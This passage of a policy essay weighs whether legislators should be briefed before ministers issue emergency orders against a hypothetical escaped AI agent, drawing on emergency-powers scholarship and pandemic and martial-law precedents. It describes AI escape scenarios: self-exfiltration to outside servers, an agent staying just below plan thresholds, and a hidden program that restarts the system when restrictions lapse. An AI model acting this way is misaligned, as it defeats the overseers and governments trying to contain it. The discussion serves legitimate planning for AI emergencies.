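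A recess can still delay reporting when the information is classified, because a member at home may have to drive to a military base or an FBI office to find a secure line. The drive could easily take longer than the briefing. Officials can reduce this delay by keeping classified details out of the first call. For example, "An agent has escaped and we are about to shut down a hosting company" reveals few secrets, and officials can share the intelligence behind it later.

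Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their election entitles them to receive secrets. Their aides do, and clearances can take months to get. If a committee hires an AI specialist in the week of a crisis, the minister's experts therefore won't be able to brief that person fully. The committee would have to get the specialist cleared well in advance, much as the NRC's commissioners approve their contingency plans ahead of time.

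Few legislators could check the technical evidence themselves. Two exceptions are Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, and Jay Obernolte, who has a master's in artificial intelligence, and their training helps explain why they sponsored the main AI emergency bills. Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. GAO has since built up a science and technology team, but the team mostly writes studies that take months.

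A legislator without a technical background can usefully ask how long the shutdown will last, who else will lose service, and whether anyone has called the hosting company. But she needs an aide who can read the log to judge whether it shows an escape, and that aide must be available, have a security clearance and be allowed on the call.

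## Should legislators be briefed first?

Legislators without technical expertise may still have good reasons to want a briefing before a minister signs an emergency order. Whether the law should require one depends partly on values, but much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how fast AI threats develop and whether a legislature can undo a bad order once it is in force.

### The case for acting first

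The argument for letting the minister sign first has four premises:

1. Some AI threats do grave harm within hours.
2. A required briefing adds hours to the response.
3. Legislators can add little in that time.
4. Review afterwards is enough to correct mistakes and abuses.

None of the 2026 incidents described above did grave harm within hours, so the evidence for very fast threats comes from scenarios. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window," a short period when a capable AI system has escaped but hasn't yet built up spare copies elsewhere. The agent in the hypothetical case is in that window at 11 p.m., and nobody knows how long it would last. A legislature can't rewrite the law in the middle of the first escape, so the law would have to permit fast action beforehand. A sceptic could fairly object that a country shouldn't design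 its emergency law around something that has never happened, but permission to act fast does little damage if officials don't abuse it.

A briefing doesn't always add hours, because it can happen during the drafting or go to a deputy. A required committee meeting or vote in the middle of the night would be much harder to speed up.

Posner and Vermeule (2009), in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, argue in detail that legislators can add little in a crisis. They compare the American responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Borrowing from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist of the 1920s and 1930s, they argue that legislatures "come too late." Before a crisis, members have little reason to prepare for a danger that few voters worry about. Once the crisis begins, a legislature with hundreds of members, two chambers and committees can rarely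 decide anything quickly.

The executive therefore moves first, often by interpreting an old law broadly. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 law that let them make loans but not buy companies, so they structured what was in effect a purchase as a loan. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic looks similar.

Legislators also improved the measures proposed in the same two crises, though this took days or weeks. After September 11, the White House asked for open-ended authority to "deter and pre-empt" terrorism, and within days Congress had limited that authority to action against those connected with the attacks. In 2008 the House rejected the Treasury's plan to spend $700 billion on mortgage assets, and share prices fell sharply. About two weeks after the original proposal, Congress passed a new version that let the Treasury buy shares in troubled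 banks, a power the Treasury hadn't requested. It was using that power before the end of October.

A legislature that needs two weeks to improve a bank rescue is too slow to help much with a decision a minister has to make at 1 a.m., but it could do a lot to improve an order that will last three months.

The premise about later review is the weakest. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) give the best-known argument for it in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. They distinguish "police patrols," in which legislators routinely inspect what agencies do, from "fire alarms," in which they wait for citizens, companies or interest groups to complain. Fire alarms save legislators from spending time on decisions nobody minds, so a Congress that seems passive may still be in control.

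A company whose model the government has just shut down will usually complain within hours, so the fire alarm should work well against needless orders. It won't ring if the company has agreed to keep quiet. Nor will it ring when officials ignore a real danger, because the people whom the model will later harm don't know about it yet. (A duty to brief before acting has the same gap, since it applies only when officials plan to act.)

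Legislators must also decide whether to believe the complaint, since a company has a strong incentive to call a justified order a mistake. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) ask when legislators learn anything from such alarms.

Posner and Vermeule defend executive speed but are pessimistic about later review. After Watergate, Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents, including the War Powers Resolution. Then public anger cooled, the coalitions behind the laws broke up, and Congress mostly stopped enforcing them. Posner and Vermeule think popularity limits presidents more than statutes do. The Bush administration claimed less power in 2008 than in 2001 because it had lost public trust. If they are right, a popular government could shut down almost any company it chose.

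Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) challenge this theory in *The Bound Executive* with evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many governments met more resistance from courts and legislatures than the theory predicts.

### The case for briefing first

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Officials can misuse the power to shut down a company's systems, or use it by mistake.
2. The effects may be irreversible.
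3. Having to explain an order beforehand deters officials with weak cases.
4. Exceptions cover the true emergencies.

Few people would dispute that officials can misuse this power. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* notes that a recent American president considered using emergency powers to overturn an election result. A government that could switch off a popular chatbot a week before a vote would face a similar temptation.

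It is less clear that a briefing would stop them. In March 1942 Congress knowingly passed a law to enforce the army's orders against Japanese Americans, before the army had carried out most of the removals. Ackerman (2004) points out in *The Emergency Constitution* that even Justice Hugo Black, a great defender of civil liberties, voted to uphold the policy in 1944. Congress didn't compensate the survivors until 1988. Legislators who are briefed can catch one official's error or grudge, but a briefing offers little protection against a fear they share.

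The Japanese American case also counts against relying on later review, since 44 years is a long time to wait for a correction.

Even if a minister later lifts a suspension, a small company might already have gone bankrupt, and its customers might never return. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because officials can't call back an agent that has spread to a thousand servers. Irreversibility therefore favours briefing legislators first only before orders that nobody can undo, as the break-even model suggested.

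The claim about deterrence is plausible but almost impossible to test, because nobody counts the orders that ministers decided not to sign. Someone who favours acting first would say that a minister who must explain an order an hour after signing it has nearly the same reason to be careful. That seems mostly right, but a minister who hears a good objection before signing can simply drop the idea. After signing, she would have to admit a public mistake, so she is more likely to defend a weak order than withdraw it.

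Exceptions have worked poorly because presidents have mostly decided for themselves when one applied. Ackerman doubts that careful wording can fix this unless someone else shares in the decision. "Lawyers are cheap," he writes, and a president can always find good ones to stretch a definition.

### Scarry on thinking and Ackerman on time limits

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, challenges an assumption behind all such exceptions, that an emergency leaves no time to think. She told David Johnson of the Boston Review that governments often make "the spurious claim" that speed rules out ordinary deliberation. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), which discusses Scarry's book of that name, explains that she sees habit as a kind of thinking, so people who act on already formed habits in an emergency are thinking, although they may not recognise it.

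The Christian Century lists the book's four main examples: CPR, contracts between communities to help each other after a fire or flood, Switzerland's nuclear shelters, and the American Constitution's rules for going to war. Someone who has practised CPR can start at once because they did the thinking in a classroom months earlier. This is a good argument for rehearsing AI emergencies with legislators, but a much weaker one for calling them at 1 a.m., when they would be hearing about self-copying agents for the first time. The rules for going to war require deliberation first, but presidents have often acted without it.

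Ackerman doesn't argue for briefing first either, although people who worry about emergency powers often draw on his work. He was writing about the detention of suspects after terrorist attacks. He feared a government "too strong in the long run" more than one too weak at the start, so he would let the executive act alone briefly and then make the emergency harder and harder to continue.

| Period | Support needed to keep the emergency going |
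|---|---|
| First week, or up to two weeks if the legislature isn't sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each two months after that | 80% |

Ackerman proposed giving opposition members most seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents, because a government that needs opposition votes has a strong reason to hide embarrassing facts. South Africa's constitution has a simpler voting rule, which requires a simple majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60% for later ones.

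In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object that Ackerman seems to leave the emergency powers themselves vague. An AI law could avoid this by listing the orders a minister may give.

### British pandemic rules

During Covid-19, Britain had two years of experience with letting ministers act before Parliament approved. Under the public health law that the government used for its lockdowns, a minister could make urgent regulations without asking Parliament first. The regulations lapsed after 28 days unless both Houses approved them, but long recesses didn't count towards the 28 days.

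The first English lockdown took effect at 1 p.m. on March 26, 2020, the day after the House of Commons had left for an early Easter break. Members debated the lockdown regulations 39 days later, on May 4, after the government had already amended them. Under the seven-day rule in the Civil Contingencies Act, the regulations would have lapsed in early April unless Parliament had voted to approve them.

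The Hansard Society, a charity that studies the British Parliament, tracked coronavirus regulations until early 2022 and counted more than 500. The great majority took effect before either House had debated them. Many were minor, such as changes to companies' filing deadlines, and most used a procedure under which a regulation stands unless either House votes against it.

Neither House voted down any of the regulations. Members may have agreed with them all, as they might in a pandemic, or review may have come too late to matter. The figures don't show which, but two features of the process suggest that timing played a part. Members could only accept or reject the regulations, not amend them. And rejecting a rule that millions of people were already following would have caused confusion that an earlier vote would have avoided.

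The government also had more time than it had claimed. In September 2020, after protests from its own members, it promised to hold votes before significant national measures took effect, wherever possible. The Prime Minister announced a second national lockdown on October 31, the Commons approved it on November 4, and it began the next day. A legislature has time to vote on the response to an infection that doubles every week or two, but probably not to an agent that doubles every six hours. Still, the British experience shows that officials can keep acting first long after they need to, because it is easier.

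### Two and a half hours in Seoul

A legislature can act within hours, as South Korea's National Assembly did in 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3. Police and soldiers tried to control the parliament building, and some members climbed over fences to get in. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted to demand an end to martial law, and nobody voted against. The constitution requires the president to comply when a majority of all members makes this demand. At about 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring martial law, Yoon announced that he would lift it.

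That is faster than the hypothetical committee chair's flight, and it shows that legislatures can act within hours. But a vote on an AI threat would differ in important ways.

The South Korean members needed no briefing because they had heard the declaration, could see soldiers outside, and knew what martial law meant from their country's history. Before voting on an escaped agent, members would have to understand the evidence, which took the experts in the hypothetical case two hours. Members in Seoul also had an unusually strong motive to turn up, since the declaration banned the Assembly's own activities. Members asked to discuss a hosting company's servers would probably be less determined to attend.

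Even so, 110 members didn't vote. If the constitution had required two-thirds of all members, the motion would have failed by ten votes.

The Assembly was also cancelling a measure that the president had already taken. The vote is therefore evidence that legislators can review a measure quickly afterward, but it doesn't establish that they could approve one in advance without delaying it. The vote worked because it bound the president, whereas a US president could veto a similar resolution.

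### Agreeing on the plan beforehand

If explaining the danger takes most of the time, officials can do much of the explaining months earlier. In March, for example, the oversight body could tell the committee that if two experts confirmed an escaped model was running on servers its developer didn't control, the minister would order the hosting company to disconnect those servers for 72 hours. If a model then escaped in August, the chair would need to hear only a sentence or two, and a deputy could follow it just as well.

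Several proposals would set the terms of an emergency response in advance. The London think tank Chatham House recommends emergency powers that start automatically when predefined conditions are met, subject to scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A legislative committee that could read the plans could spot mismatches, such as a hosting company expecting an instruction from a ministry that expects the company to act alone.

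Thresholds need exact definitions to work. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that experts define loss of control in very different ways, and warned that this could encourage people to "cry wolf" over minor events. A committee that approved a plan for "loss of control" without defining the term might later discover that the minister had used it against a customer service bot that ignored its instructions.

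When a plan is agreed in advance, nobody outside the executive checks whether it fits the facts once an emergency happens. The plan also covers only dangers that somebody foresaw, and members may forget the briefing or be replaced by people who didn't attend it. An agent that could read the plan's thresholds might stay just below them, so the committee may need to keep some details secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice a bad plan.

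### Automatic circuit-breakers

A legislature can go further and authorise a measure that takes effect in an emergency without a further decision. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index falls by 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020 without having to notify Congress first. Nuclear reactors and power grids also have automatic shutdowns.

Gruetzemacher argues that such circuit-breakers suit accidents, as when many AI systems compete for resources faster than people can follow, because disconnecting the systems from each other ends the danger. A hostile AI system adapts to whatever officials do, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation against it, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and eventually power supplies. More senior people would have to authorise each step, and each would stay in place until officials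 had verified that the threat was gone.

The agent in the hypothetical case is hostile in this sense, so it calls for deliberate escalation. But it has not yet spread, and officials have the least time to deliberate during that short window. A legislature could address this by automating only the mildest step. A hosting company's software might cut off a suspicious customer's machines for a few minutes, while anything broader or longer would need the minister's approval.

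False alarms are the main reason to keep automatic measures mild. Suppose a country has 5,000 hosting companies, and the detector at each one wrongly flags ordinary traffic as a self-copying agent once in 10,000 days. The country would then have about 182 false alarms a year. If one real escape happens each year, more than 99% of the automatic shutdowns would be mistakes. Mistaken shutdowns of 15 minutes each would add up to about 46 hours of lost service across all the companies, which seems tolerable, but if each lasted a 48-hour weekend, the total would be about a year.

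An automatic measure causes no delay and still has the legislature's approval, but no one checks each use of it. If the detector is badly designed, it will keep making the same mistake until somebody reviews the record, and no official will have made a decision to answer for. An attacker could also set off the detector on purpose to knock a hospital's servers offline. Gruetzemacher adds that automatic triggers are generally poorly suited to shutting down critical infrastructure such as power plants, where a false alarm could do enormous harm.

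### Freezing before deleting

A law can also let the minister take a temporary step alone and require a briefing before a permanent one. In the hypothetical case, the minister would order the hosting company at 1:15 a.m. to freeze the two copies without erasing them. The committee chair would have until, say, Monday to object before anyone deleted the copies or extended the freeze.

This meets the strongest points on both sides and, for most orders, seems the best answer to whether legislators should be briefed first. Experts also get frozen copies to study, which may help them find other copies.

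Some temporary steps do permanent damage. If the hosting company also runs software that monitors patients at home, a freeze of a few hours could kill somebody. The minister might not know about the software at 1:15 a.m., and briefing legislators first would help only if one of them did. A minister who orders only short freezes would also never have to brief legislators first, even though a company frozen for three days every month could go out of business.

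### Notice sent with the order

Officials can send the committee a copy of the order when they serve it on the company. This takes almost no extra work, because the order is already written. A law stricter than the FRONTIER Act could require them to send the order immediately and their reasons within three days.

Under this arrangement, the order itself would set off what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm. Legislators would learn of every order, including those the company would rather keep quiet. But the notice can't stop anything, and at 1:15 a.m. it will probably sit unread until morning. Legislators also wouldn't learn from it about threats that led to no order.

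### When emergency measures expire

A lapse clause lets officials act immediately but ends their measures unless the legislature renews them. For AI, however, this creates a danger that Ackerman didn't need to consider. Gruetzemacher warns that officials who relax their measures before eliminating a hostile system may have to start over. The paper describes a hypothetical system that leaves behind a small program to monitor the news and restart it once the restrictions end. If the statute gave the expiry date, the program could be set in advance to restart the system after that date.

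Ackerman's rising majorities would make this worse. At the 80% stage, 21 of the 100 US senators could end the measures while copies were still hidden on people's computers. A legislature could reduce the risk by letting restrictions on the company, which may be innocent, lapse on Ackerman's schedule, while allowing measures against the copies to continue by simple majority. Before each vote, the oversight body would have to report whether any copies remained.

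Legislators can also defeat a lapse clause by renewing everything out of habit or never reviewing anything. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end a national emergency. Congress ignored this requirement for decades, while presidents renewed an emergency over Iran every year from 1980 onwards. Under Ackerman's rules, that emergency would have needed the support of 80% of Congress by its eighth month.
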